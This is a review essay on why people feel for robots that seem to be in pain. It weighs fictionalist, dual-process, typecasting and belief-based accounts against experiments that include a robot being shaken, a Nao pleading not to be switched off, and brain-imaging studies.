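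Fiala, Arico and Nichols explain why the slow process would reject pain by saying that in our culture it is a platitude that robots cannot have pain or emotions. They infer that people who stop to think should resist ascribing any mental state to a robot. Sytsma objects that the platitude covers only pain and emotion. He and Edouard Machery found that people tended to say that a simple robot called Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain. The disagreement about seeing matters little for the robot with the bent arm, since both sides expect people to deny its pain on reflection.

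If two processes are at work, more people should say that the robot is in pain when they have only a second to answer. Researchers have also made people think harder by printing a question in hard-to-read type, and this should make more of them deny it. Fictional dualism gives no reason to expect either effect, although a hurried person might forget to mention that she was speaking within a fiction.

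A fast impression explains the flinch better than it explains a refusal to bend the arm again, because after a minute the slow process has had time to correct the impression. Defenders of the model could say that each whimper renews the impression, but somebody who refuses before hearing another whimper must have a different reason.

### Believing that the robot may feel something

Some people may believe the robot is in pain, or think it might be. This is the simplest explanation, and the main evidence against it is people's denials that the robot feels anything. But people can say "it feels nothing" without being certain. Most people who are sure a gun is unloaded still won't point it at a friend. Likewise, someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the robot feels pain has a reason to let go of its arm, especially as she loses nothing by letting go, and she could still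 answer "no" when asked whether it hurts.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that people deny humanlike capacities to robots partly to avoid discomfort about using them for unpleasant work. If so, a denial that robots feel may not show what someone would think without that motive. The participants in Geneva, however, had no such motive at the end of the workshop, when a denial could only make their earlier protests look more foolish.

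Statements that a robot does feel are no easier to interpret. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes attributing a mental state to a robot from being committed to its reality. Someone who says "that hurt it" has attributed pain, but may have been describing the robot's behaviour or speaking within a story. Koban and Banks also distinguish rating a robot's mental capacities from stating outright that it has a mind. A person could rate a robot's capacity to feel pain at three out of ten and still say that it has no mind. Researchers who want to know whether people believe a robot's pain is real therefore need to ask them directly, and preferably also ask how confident they are.

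### Intuitive mind-body dualism

A robot's metal body seems a good reason to doubt that it can feel, but people who think of minds as separate from bodies may disagree. Their view is dualism in Descartes's sense, not Sweeney's.

Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, suggest that believing mind and body are independent may allow people to ascribe mental processes to things that are not alive. They point out that viewers easily understand a television advertisement in which a shoe thinks and talks, even though everyone knows that shoes have no nervous system. By the same reasoning, if nerves do not produce the mind, a robot does not need them to have one.

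The shoe advertisement is weak support for an alternative to fictionalism, because viewers understand it without believing that the shoe thinks. The example suggests that dualism makes it easy to imagine a mind in an unlikely body, which Sweeney could use to explain why people so readily invent characters for robots. To explain why people believe a robot is in pain, dualism has to do more than make that pain imaginable.

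Forstmann and Burgmer's experiments did not test this explanation, but one of them is relevant to it. They asked people to imagine a machine that scans a hamster and builds a molecule-for-molecule copy. People then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the copy shared the original's physical properties, such as a scar, and its mental ones, such as fear of a cruel lab intern. If the body produces the mind, the copy should have both. But the average rating was 5.77 for the physical properties and only 3.91 for the mental ones.

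In another version, the machine copied either a human scientist or a robot. Ratings for the copied scientist averaged 6.26 for physical properties and 4.92 for mental ones. Ratings for the copied robot averaged 5.93 for physical properties and 5.94 for computational abilities, which replaced mental properties. People therefore seem to have treated the robot's abilities as part of the machine. In a pretest, 23% of people said the robot had a mind, while 95% said the scientist did. People who were dualists about the scientist evidently did not attribute a mind to the robot.

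That counts against the explanation, though not decisively. Forstmann and Burgmer wanted an example of something mindless, so they took care not to describe the robot as if it were human. It solved maths puzzles and did not whimper. A dualist might think that only some robots have minds, and might take whimpering as a sign that a robot has one.

Dualism can also make people less willing to believe that a robot feels. If a mind is something beyond the body, a robot could have every part and skill that a human has and still lack a mind. Descartes denied awareness even to animals. De Freitas and colleagues found in interviews that people reasoned in a similar way about perfectly humanlike robots. Many said that such robots would lack a soul, consciousness or the ability to experience meaning, and gave biology as the reason. Someone who thinks that pain is a kind of information processing, rather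 than an immaterial event, could accept fairly easily that a suitable robot would feel it.

Bodies also seem to matter to people more than the dualist explanation implies. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people were more willing to attribute conscious experience to a creature with a human-looking body, whether a computer chip or a brain controlled it. A dualist can reply that a body is evidence of a mind even if it does not produce one. In that case, the robot's shape leads people to attribute a mind to it, and dualism at most removes an objection to doing so.

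Not everyone is a dualist, either. In a survey in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), people generally regarded digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. In *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, Forstmann and Burgmer developed a questionnaire covering eight views of mind and matter and gave it to 1,074 people. The views these people endorsed most strongly included that mind and body are distinct but affect each other, and that mental states depend on physical ones without being reducible to them. Only the first of these is dualism in the relevant sense.

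A search found no study that measured people's belief in dualism and related it to whether they thought a robot could feel, though one may exist. The new questionnaire would make such a study straightforward. It also measures panpsychism, the view that everything physical has some form of experience, which could lead someone who isn't a dualist to think a robot can feel.

### Predictions compared

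The table shows what each account implies about the whimpering robot. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that needs an assumption that is not part of the account.

| Account | Do people say that it feels pain? | Does a reminder that it is a machine weaken the response? | Does a name or back story strengthen it? | Does distress outlast the encounter? | Do people pay a cost to spare it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
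| Fictional dualism | Only within the fiction | Yes | Yes | Not for long † | Little † |
| Depiction account | Only of the character | Yes, if it interrupts their engagement | Yes, if it fits the character depicted | Not for long † | Little |
| Media equation | No prediction | No | Yes † | Yes, as with a person † | Yes, as with a person † |
| Moral typecasting | More often after deliberate harm | Yes † | Yes † | Yes † | Yes † |
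| Two-process account | More often when hurried, rarely on reflection † | It weakens the judgement but not the flinch | Not the flinch | No † | Only on impulse † |
| Action aversion | No prediction | No | No | No † | Yes, to avoid doing the act themselves |
| Plain belief | Yes, or "perhaps" | Yes, if it makes them less confident | Only if they take it as evidence of feeling † | Yes | Yes, more if they are more confident |
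| Mind-body dualism | More often if they are dualists † | No | No prediction | Yes † | Yes † |

Sweeney accepts that some characters stay with people, so a fictionalist who expects distress to pass quickly has to add that a whimpering robot is not that kind of character. Her comparison with films also suggests that people would give up little for a robot, although she doesn't specify in her model how strongly people can care about a character. Clark and Fischer go further and accept that feelings about depictions should motivate people less than ordinary feelings do.

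The media equation's predictions about distress and sacrifice depend on how literally one takes it. Taken literally, it predicts that people will feel bad for as long after hurting a robot as after hurting a person, and will make similar sacrifices to avoid either. Hardly anyone expects that. The evidence for the equation mostly concerns matters such as politeness and stereotypes, and its defenders could limit it to these without giving up much, but it would then make no prediction about lasting distress.

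Typecasting has so many daggers because it is a theory of how people attribute minds. Its predictions about distress and cost depend on the further assumption that people care more about whatever they credit with more mind. A reminder that the robot is a machine should weaken the response if it makes the robot a less plausible victim, and a name should strengthen the response by making the robot a more plausible one. The two-process account needs the platitude about robots to explain why people deny the pain on reflection. It also has to assume that the slow judgement ends the feeling, though a feeling might well continue after someone has rejected the thought behind it. Its prediction about names is clearer, because a name is not among the cues that drive the fast process.

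Fictional dualism and the depiction account make nearly the same predictions on all five points, so none of those points could distinguish them. Only a test of how they differ over makers' intentions, such as the one with the badly oiled joint, could do so. Mind-body dualism is also hard to separate from plain belief, because it explains how people come to have the belief. These two differ most clearly in what they predict about reminders. Pointing out the motor and the wires should make some believers less confident, but it should not trouble a dualist who never thought that minds depended on flesh.

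A fictionalist who concedes that the flinch is a reflex has adopted part of the two-process account. The two sides then disagree only about why the person still does not want to bend the robot's arm after she has had time to think. If a back story makes her more reluctant at that stage, the result favours the fictionalist but does not rule out typecasting, since a named robot may fit the role of victim better. Researchers would have to vary both whether the robot had a name and whether the harm was deliberate to separate the two explanations.

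Payment is ambiguous too, because people might pay to spare the robot or to spare themselves a few unpleasant minutes. Researchers could add the option of leaving the room while someone else keeps bending the arm. People who believe the robot is suffering have a reason to stay and pay, since leaving doesn't help it, but those who just dislike the sound or doing the bending can leave. People who pity an imagined character would probably leave too, as people walk out of distressing films without worrying about what happens to the characters afterwards.

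## Experiments on harmed robots

Psychologists have tested some of these predictions by describing harm to a robot, showing it on video or asking people to inflict it. They have measured how much pain people attribute to the robot, how they treat it, and how their bodies and brains respond to its apparent suffering. People do respond to a robot's signs of distress, but few of these experiments can show whether imagination, habit or belief causes the response.

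### How much pain people attribute to a harmed robot

Ward and colleagues found that people attributed more mind to a robot, a patient in a vegetative state and a dead person when short written stories described them as harmed. This tendency is called the harm-made mind. The smallest effect they reported was a modest 0.38 standard deviations.

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, noticed that Ward's story gave the robot "surprising emotional capabilities", and suspected that this had strengthened the effect. They repeated the experiment twice online, with 429 and 677 participants. Everyone read about George, a complex social robot. Half read that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear, and the other half read that it had no emotional abilities. In the first experiment, Dr Richardson,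 who looked after George, either regularly oiled its circuits or kept stabbing a scalpel into its sensors because he envied its creator. In the second, Richardson was the creator, and his reason for stabbing George was that he was bored with keeping it running.

Participants then rated how much they agreed that George could experience pain. Harm raised the ratings in both experiments, but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the first and 2% in the second. George's emotional abilities accounted for 8% and 14%. Contrary to their expectations, Wieringa and colleagues found no evidence that harm had a larger effect when George could show emotions.

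Harm changed the ratings only slightly. On the scale, 1 means "strongly disagree" that George can feel pain, 7 means "strongly agree", and 4 is the midpoint. Harm made the most difference to ratings of the emotional George in the second experiment, which averaged 2.14 among people who read about the oiling and 2.73 among people who read about the stabbing. This difference of 0.59 is about a third of the increase needed to reach the midpoint. On average, people who read about the stabbing still disagreed that George could feel pain, but less strongly.

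An average of 2.73 could include a few readers who strongly agreed. If one reader in ten had changed their rating from 1 to 7 and the rest had kept theirs, the average would have risen by about as much as it did. Ratings would also vary more if only some readers had changed their minds. After harm, ratings of the emotional George varied more in the second experiment but not in the first. Fewer people chose "strongly disagree" when Richardson harmed the robot, but that would happen whether a few readers changed their ratings a lot or many changed them a little.

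Küster and Swiderska used pictures instead of stories. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated head, which looked either human or robotic, and a hand that either pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower. Half of the heads had a burn on one side of the face. People rated the burned heads as more capable of pain, but whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no detectable difference. The table gives the average pain ratings from both sets of experiments, on the same 1-to-7 scale.

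| Experiment | Victim | Unharmed | Harmed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieringa and colleagues, first | Robot with emotional abilities | 2.61 | 2.95 | 0.34 |
| | Robot without them | 1.84 | 2.09 | 0.25 |
| Wieringa and colleagues, second | Robot with emotional abilities | 2.14 | 2.73 | 0.59 |
| | Robot without them | 1.34 | 1.57 | 0.23 |
| Küster and Swiderska | Robotic head, taser | 2.19 | 2.77 | 0.58 |
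| | Robotic head, flower | 1.93 | 2.45 | 0.52 |
| | Human head, taser | 4.97 | 5.30 | 0.33 |
| | Human head, flower | 4.32 | 5.97 | 1.65 |

All the robots, harmed or not, scored well below 4. People also reported modest empathy for the burned robotic heads, about 3.2 out of 7, compared with about 4.9 for the burned human heads.

These results give moral typecasting only limited support. Typecasting predicts that unintended harm will not have the same effect as deliberate harm, and according to Wieringa and colleagues, Ward's group found this. The replications could not confirm it, because they compared deliberate harm with kindness rather than with an accident. The harmful and kind versions of their stories also differed in other ways that might have affected the ratings. In the first experiment, Richardson attacked George's sensors only in the harmful version, and readers may well think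 that something with sensors can feel. In the second, the harmful version made clear that Richardson knew his actions harmed the robot, which comes close to telling readers that George could suffer.

In Küster and Swiderska's pictures, the burn raised the pain ratings even when the hand was offering a flower. The idea that people see a victim because they have seen a wrongdoer does not easily explain this. Typecasting can still explain it, since people also see the recipient of kindness as a moral patient, and every picture showed a hand doing something kind or cruel. But the idea that people imagine a character explains the result at least as well, because a burn strongly suggests that a creature is in pain.

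Both methods also make it hard to tell what participants believe from what they imagine. George exists only in a story, so a reader who rates its capacity for pain at 5 may be describing what is true in the story rather than what she thinks of robots. The unburned human heads averaged less than 5, although almost everyone would presumably give a real person a 7. Some participants probably rated a person and others a computer graphic. Those who saw a robotic head may have been similarly unsure whether to judge a machine or a character.

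Readers condemned the stabbing much more than they attributed pain to George. In the second experiment, the stabbing averaged 2.72 and the oiling 5.15 on a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"). George's emotional abilities had no detectable effect on these ratings, although they affected the pain ratings more than the harm did. People's disapproval therefore seems to depend little on how much pain they think a robot feels. They may have been judging Richardson more than the damage to George.

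### Whether harm makes a mind or denies one

In Ward's experiments, harm increased ratings of the victim's mind in general as well as its capacity for pain. Wieringa and colleagues could not reproduce the general increase. Their participants rated George on 18 other capacities, such as experiencing fear and making plans, and harm made no significant difference overall.

The researchers then divided this overall result into two opposing effects. In the second experiment, harm raised the mind ratings by 0.20 points through the pain ratings, since people who gave George higher pain ratings also gave it higher mind ratings. But among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing gave mind ratings 0.21 points lower. The two effects add up to −0.01, which is practically zero. The corresponding effects in the first experiment were similar, at 0.13 and −0.18.

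Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both humanise and dehumanise a harmed robot. They suggest that readers may deny George a mind to justify the harm, as people who eat meat do with animals. Readers may also quickly see George as a suffering victim and then correct that impression, or find a robot with feelings eerie and resist the idea. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, which examines whether empathy makes people like a robot more, also reports a negative residual effect of showing a robot in a harmful situation.

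A simpler explanation is that the stabbing made readers a little more willing to grant George pain but did not change their view of the rest of its mind. Pain and mind ratings would still be correlated, because people who are generous about one tend to be generous about the other. A reader who gave George a 3 for pain after the harmful story might have given it only a 2 after the story about oiling. Her mind rating would therefore resemble those of people who gave a 2 after the oiling story, and would be lower than those of people who gave a 3 after it. This would produce the negative effect even if no reader had dehumanised George.

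The suggestion about quick impressions is more useful because it matches the two-process account's testable prediction about hurried answers. Wieringa and colleagues set no time limit, but they cite research in which people saw more victims in offensive but apparently harmless acts when they had to answer quickly.

### Shaking a robot, and switching it off

In experiments for her doctoral thesis, Wieringa had people shake a real robot. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that the robot sometimes did nothing and sometimes gave a pitiful cry or enlarged its eyes to look sad. People felt guiltier when it reacted. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, the right display can also make people slightly more inclined to believe that a robot is in pain, which fits the small changes in the ratings of George.

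In another experiment, the longer participants shook the robot, the less of a tedious task they had to do. *Humans can feel emotions for robots, especially those in distress* reports that most people preferred to shake the robot when it was silent, but chose the task when it made distressed noises.

This result counts against action aversion, because Wieringa said that people seemed to have no difficulty shaking the silent robot. The experiment also shows that people will put up with a few minutes of boredom to avoid a robot's apparent distress, but fictionalists can accept that people make such small sacrifices for characters. It is also unclear whether participants chose the task to spare the robot or to spare themselves.

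A robot's words can have a similar effect. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta, while an experimenter in another room secretly chose its replies. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot pleaded not to be switched off and said it was scared of the dark that would follow.

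Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched the robot off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after the plea and just under 5 seconds without it. In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, Briggs and Scheutz also concluded from their first experiments that a robot's protests and displays of distress can lead people to behave more ethically.

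Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they did so. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Some gave other reasons, such as curiosity about what it would do next or worry about pressing the wrong thing. Taken literally, the expressions of pity imply that the speakers thought the robot could be frightened, but people also explain their feelings about fictional characters this way, without adding "in the story" each time. The researchers asked participants how likeable and lifelike the robot seemed, but not whether its fear was real.

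The experiment also bears on Sweeney's view that a fuller character should make people care more. Half of the participants had met a chatty robot, which joked about eating a pizza as big as itself and looked forward to its birthday. The others had met a businesslike one, which just recorded their answers. Horstmann and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many people left the robot on. Among people who switched off a pleading robot, those who had met the chatty one took about 6 seconds and those who had met the businesslike one took about 14. The researchers think that the businesslike robot's emotional outburst confused people. If so, the delay before switching it off partly reflects surprise and is a poor measure of pity.

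Sweeney could reply that the plea gave even the businesslike robot a character by presenting it as afraid of the dark. She could also point to an experiment cited by Wieringa and colleagues, in which people were more reluctant to hit a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading about its preferences and experiences. The evidence that a back story matters is mixed. A story may have more effect when the robot does little else to suggest a character, but nobody has compared the two experiments under the same conditions.

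Participants in Horstmann's experiment could leave the robot on without defying anyone, but people behave differently when an experimenter tells them to cause harm. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot played the student who receives electric shocks for wrong answers. All the participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts, although they showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable. In the version that the researchers used for comparison, 40% went that far with a human student. In another experiment, all the participants followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did so.

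These results show that the refusals in Geneva were not typical. The participants there had named and dressed their robots, and could see that other people were also refusing. The obedience experiment counts against a literal reading of the media equation, since people were much more willing to shock a robot than a person. It fits the fictionalist prediction that people can feel sorry for a robot without giving up much for it. It would also fit if people only weakly believed that the robot felt pain, because someone who thinks that pain is unlikely may well give in to an experimenter.

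Believing that a robot can perceive abuse does not always stop people from abusing it. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* (Chin, Haring and Kim, 2023) describes a study of children aged 5 to 9 who abused a robot, apparently because they were curious about how it would react. More than half of them said that the robot could perceive the abuse. Since other people spare robots that they think feel nothing, how people treat a robot is an unreliable guide to what they believe about it.

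### Skin, brain waves and scans

People can choose their answers and actions, so some researchers have looked for responses that are harder to control. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed viewers videos of violence against a person or a Pleo robot. The viewers reported negative feelings and empathy for the robot, and skin measurements showed that they were physically aroused. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that 14 people then watched such videos in a brain scanner. Their brains responded similarly to affection towards the robot and the human, but abuse of the human caused more concern.

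Later writers summarise this scanning study differently. *Can You Activate Me?*, a review of research on robots and the brain, states that violence against a human and violence against a robot produced no differences in areas of emotional resonance. Chin and colleagues emphasise the similar activation in regions such as the amygdala and the insula, which are involved in emotion. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, instead describe a stronger response to violence against the person in the right putamen, also involved in emotion. These summaries are partly compatible, since many regions could respond to both victims and some could respond more to the human. However, finding no difference among 14 people is weak evidence that none exists.

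In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded the electrical brain activity of 15 students as they looked at photographs of human and robot hands. Some pictures showed a knife or similar object cutting a finger, and others showed it lying slightly to one side. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the painful pictures seemed to produce a larger wave than the harmless ones only when the hand was human. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, they produced a larger wave for both human and robot hands.

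That earlier difference is uncertain. Pain had a statistically significant effect for human hands and not for robot hands, but, as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge, the difference between these two effects was not itself significant. The later similarity is also uncertain, because a study of 15 people could easily miss a moderate difference. When the students rated the pictures afterwards, the gap between painful and harmless pictures was larger for human hands. The robot hand also had the same basic shape as a human one, so people may have responded partly to the sight of a cut finger, whether human or robotic.

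Cross and colleagues examined whether people respond more to a robot's pain after getting to know the robot. Their 26 participants took home a Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with a screen for a face and small forklift arms, and spent an average of just over three hours with it over five days. Before and after, they lay in a scanner and watched videos of an actor or a Cozmo apparently receiving painful or pleasant electrical stimulation to the head. The actor winced and clenched her teeth. In one pain video, Cozmo rolled rapidly backwards, tilted its eyes down and raised its arms.

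Cross and colleagues used the fact that a brain region usually responds less to something it has just responded to. If the same mechanism handles human and robot pain, it should respond less to a robot in pain shown straight after a human in pain. They expected this reduction to increase once people had got to know Cozmo, but it did not. The participants also felt no closer to the robot than before. Excluding the people who had spent the least time with Cozmo did not change the main result.

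Sweeney's model would suggest some increase, since several days of play should give a robot a fuller character. But a null result from 26 people is not strong evidence against it, and a few hours of play may not be enough. Participants also rated Cozmo's expressions of pain and pleasure as less intense than the actor's. If people respond less to a robot's pain than to a human's, it may be because they doubt that the robot feels anything, or because they find its expressions less convincing. Cross and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people have had a lifetime of practice with humans and hardly any with robots.

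### Why a shared brain response is not a belief

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people can attribute humanity to robots and feel their pain. The second claim is reasonable if it means that people respond emotionally to a robot's apparent pain, but this response does not imply that they believe the robot is in pain.

Cross and colleagues located each participant's pain network using responses to scenes in *Partly Cloudy*, an animated Pixar film, such as one in which an alligator bites the main character. This method is sensible, but it works only because these brain regions respond to the pain of cartoon characters. Nobody who watches the film thinks that a real animal has been bitten, so a robot can also activate the network without people believing that it is really hurt.

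Suzuki and colleagues describe an experiment in which some of the same brain regions were active when participants received electric shocks to the hand and when they watched a partner receive them. An onlooker whose brain responds this way does not conclude that her own hand has been shocked, so activity in these regions cannot by itself show who she thinks is hurt, or whether she thinks anyone is.

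The brain response that people showed to both robot and human hands is an especially poor sign of belief. Suzuki and colleagues cite earlier research that compared photographs with cartoons of people in painful situations. The early part of the brain's response was weaker for cartoons, but the later part depended on whether people were paying attention to the pain, not on how real the picture looked. Suzuki and colleagues found the clearest similarity between responses to humans and robots in this later part, so the similarity could simply mean that people paid attention to the knife in both cases.

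Most of the rival accounts predict some overlap in brain activity. A person who pities an imagined creature, applies a social habit or half believes in the robot's pain might well show the same response. To separate these explanations, researchers could show everyone the same video of a robot and vary what people believe about it, for example by telling some viewers that it has a program that simulates distress and others that engineers are unsure whether it can feel. A brain response that changed with this information would be more likely to be a sign of belief, though it might also reflect greater interest in a robot that could be conscious.

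Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, point out that earlier studies used only a narrow range of humans and robots. They first surveyed 63 people to find photographs in which a robot's pain was subtle. Another 39 adults then viewed and rated photographs of human and robot faces, either undergoing a painful touch or in a neutral condition. The researchers measured their brain activity using near-infrared light to detect changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Using a wider range of faces is an improvement because a response to Pleo or Cozmo might depend on how that robot looks. But photographs still leave out the movement and sound that prompt much of the response to the bent arm.

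### How long the distress lasts

Sweeney expects spectators to get over a robot's suffering about as quickly as they get over a sad film. The responses described so far mostly occurred during the encounter or in the minutes after it. Horstmann and colleagues gave participants an anxiety questionnaire soon after they decided whether to switch off the robot, and the average score was 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 4. People who had met the chatty robot liked it more and, as a result, felt more stress, but by less than a tenth of a point. Sweeney would expect such low scores. However, half of the participants had heard no plea, and switching off a robot is less upsetting than watching somebody torture one. People who watched the abuse videos did report negative feelings afterwards, but they could still have forgotten the videos by the next day.

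The second scan in Cross's study addresses whether people stop reacting to a robot's pain once its novelty has worn off. Cross and colleagues found no reliable change in people's ratings of the robot's pain and pleasure after five days. This result does not support the idea that people are merely surprised by an unfamiliar machine, though a larger study might have found a small decline. It also does not show that anyone remained upset between the two scans.

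Guilt may last longer than a spectator's distress. Someone who made a robot cry could stop pitying it within minutes and still feel guilty a week later. Sweeney's claim is about people who watch, so lasting guilt among people who cause the harm would not refute it. But it would limit how much the comparison with films can explain, since a film audience has usually done nothing to feel guilty about.

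## What people believe about robot pain

According to fictionalist accounts, people pity the robot without believing that it is in pain. The experiments on harmed robots mostly do not show whether people believe the robot is in pain, because the researchers asked how much pain a robot could feel and not whether the pain was real.

### What a rating leaves open

Suppose the person at the table lets go of the arm and then rates the robot's capacity for pain at 3 out of 7. Her rating could mean several things. She may think the robot probably feels nothing but might feel something. She may be sure it feels something, though less than she would. She may be speaking loosely, as people do when they say a phone is dying, and mean only that the robot reacts when its elbow bends too far. Or she may be describing the small creature she imagined a moment ago. Only the last interpretation supports fictionalism,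 and the rating doesn't show which one is correct.

Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* that a scale treats having a mind as a matter of degree, which is a contentious assumption. A yes-or-no question avoids this assumption, but it gives people who are unsure no answer to choose, and those who answer "yes" may still be speaking loosely or describing what is true within a story.

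Datteri distinguishes between folk-ontological stances, which are ordinary people's views about whether a robot's mental states are real. The table applies these stances to the bent arm, in a case where a person has said "that hurt it" and somebody asks her what she meant.

| Stance | What she believes | What she might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The robot really is in pain | "It felt pain when I bent its arm." |
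| Non-realism | Anything that does not include believing that the robot is in pain | "I wouldn't go so far as to say it's in pain." |
| Eliminativism | The robot is not in pain | "Nothing in there can hurt." |
| Reductionism | The robot is not in pain, but something physical or computational is going on that makes the word reasonable | "The elbow sensor went over its limit. That's all I meant." |
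| Fictionalism | The robot is in pain in a story or game | "I was imagining a little creature, and I hurt it." |
| Agnosticism | Nothing either way | "I've no idea whether it can feel." |

Eliminativism, reductionism, fictionalism and agnosticism are all forms of non-realism, and a person can hold some of them together. For example, someone can believe both that the machine feels nothing and that the creature in her story is hurt, which makes her an eliminativist and a fictionalist. Sweeney's model describes such a person. A questionnaire that allows only one answer would force her to choose between two of her beliefs.

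Reductionism could explain how people can say that a robot is hurt without imagining that it is. An engineer who says "it hates that" may be referring only to a sensor reading. But reductionism does not explain why people pity robots, because people don't feel sorry for sensor readings.

Datteri uses the word "attribute" more narrowly than many psychologists do. By his definition, someone attributes pain to a robot only if she believes it is in pain, so saying "that hurt it" is not enough. He also distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, which means choosing to treat it as true for some purpose. A technician might decide to assume that the robot dislikes having its arm bent, because the assumption helps him predict when it will whimper. Datteri calls this instrumentalism and does not count it as a stance about what is real, because the technician can make the assumption without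 believing it.

### A pilot survey of stances

Thellman, Datteri and colleagues asked people directly whether they think robots have minds. They recruited a convenience sample of Swedish speakers aged 18 to 60 and analysed the answers of 66. Participants rated their agreement with three statements and then chose the one that suited them best. The realist statement was that today's robots have thoughts and intentions; the anti-realist statement, which corresponds to eliminativism, was that they lack genuine thoughts and intentions; and the agnostic statement was "I don't know". Participants then did the same for robots in principle, including future ones.

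For today's robots, 47 people (71%) chose anti-realism, 16 (24%) agnosticism and 3 (5%) realism. For robots in principle, anti-realism fell to 34 (52%), while agnosticism rose to 20 (30%) and realism to 12 (18%). The changes in anti-realism and realism were statistically significant, but the change in agnosticism was not. Anti-realists mostly said that robots run programs and have no biology or consciousness. The realists said the answer depended on how one defined thinking.

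To see whether people would change their minds, the researchers gave them 15 claims to consider, such as that thinking requires a nervous system or that bacteria can think. Participants then chose a stance on robots in principle again, and 60 of the 66 kept the same one. Thellman and colleagues suggest that the stances may therefore be beliefs, which tend to resist revision, rather than positions people had merely accepted. This evidence is weak, as they partly concede, because the second choice came soon after the first, the claims did not push people in any particular direction, and people like to appear consistent. The researchers also did not ask again about today's robots, which the puzzle is about.

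The small number of realists favours fictionalism, but the survey did not include a fictionalist option. Someone who imagines characters for robots would presumably choose anti-realism, because she agrees that robots lack genuine thoughts. Reductionists and people who have never imagined anything about a robot would presumably choose it too. Participants also gave their views about robots in general, without watching a robot show pain-like behaviour.

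The survey also didn't cover pain, because Thellman and colleagues deliberately excluded feelings and sensations and asked about thoughts and intentions. People's answers about one kind of mental state are a poor guide to their answers about another. Sytsma and Machery's participants tended to say that the robot Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain, although philosophers usually class both as conscious experiences. If the Swedish participants were similar, fewer than 5% would have said that today's robots feel pain.

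The agnostics are more of a problem for fictionalism. If a quarter of the people who spare robots are unsure whether robots think, caution could explain why those people spare them. But "I don't know" is an easy answer to give, and someone may choose it when she is nearly certain that robots have no thoughts. Some agnostics in the survey said they knew little about the subject or found the word "thinking" unclear, which is different from suspecting that a particular robot might be suffering.

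### People who say that a robot has a mind

Belief in robot minds looks far more common in another set of studies. In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2024) reanalysed six studies in which 967 people met or watched Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Depending on the study, Ray took tests of whether it understood other minds, played, worked on a task, or behaved well or badly towards somebody. Participants rated 20 of Ray's mental capacities from 1 to 7, which Koban and Banks call mind perception, and answered yes or no when asked whether Ray had a mind, which they call mind ascription.

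About half of the participants said that Ray had a mind. But the average rating of Ray's capacity for feelings, such as happiness, was below the midpoint of 4 in all six studies, ranging from 2.55 to 3.73. Many of those who said Ray had a mind probably doubted whether it felt anything.

People who gave Ray a higher rating for feelings were still more likely to say "yes". Each extra point multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 1.76, if the other ratings stayed the same, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Ratings of Ray's ability to sense things and act on them had a weaker link with the decision, and ratings of its social and moral abilities had no reliable link.

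The title suggests that people first sense feelings in a robot and then conclude that it has a mind, but Koban and Banks acknowledge that the order could be reversed. People answered both questions after seeing the robot, so someone who had already decided that Ray had a mind may have raised their ratings to match.

Several things could explain why half of these people said "yes" when only 5% of the Swedish participants were realists. Koban and Banks's participants could not say that they were unsure. They had just watched a robot whose hidden operator made it seem to understand people, and they had to judge it by what they had seen and heard. They were also answering about Ray rather than robots in general, and "Ray", like "Robovie", could mean either the machine or the character it depicted. The result is therefore compatible with fictionalism, but also with the view that they meant "yes"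 literally.

People's denials are also hard to trust. Koban and Banks mention that people may be unwilling to admit that they sensed a mind in a machine, because they realise that they broke a norm by treating a crude device socially. Someone who has just said "sorry" to a robot would then have a reason to deny that it has a mind. The Geneva participants may have felt the same embarrassment, which is another reason not to rely on their agreement that a Pleo feels nothing.

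### Feeling bad and calling it irrational

Fictionalists would have better evidence if people said, without prompting, that they felt bad for a robot they knew felt nothing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, collected some remarks like this. Each of their 201 participants watched one video, about 35 seconds long, of somebody mistreating a robot. One video showed a person breaking the legs off a spider-like robot one by one, another showed people kicking and pushing a two-legged robot until it fell over, and a third showed people hitting, shoving and taunting a humanoid. Participants then rated their feelings and wrote down what they thought.

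One viewer of the leg-breaking video wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." Another wrote that the robot had no feelings but that the video was a bit sad "for some reason". *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quotes similar responses, including one from a viewer who thought the treatment was morally acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain". That paper apparently describes the same participants as the source of the first two quotations, since the sample size, ages and anger scores match.

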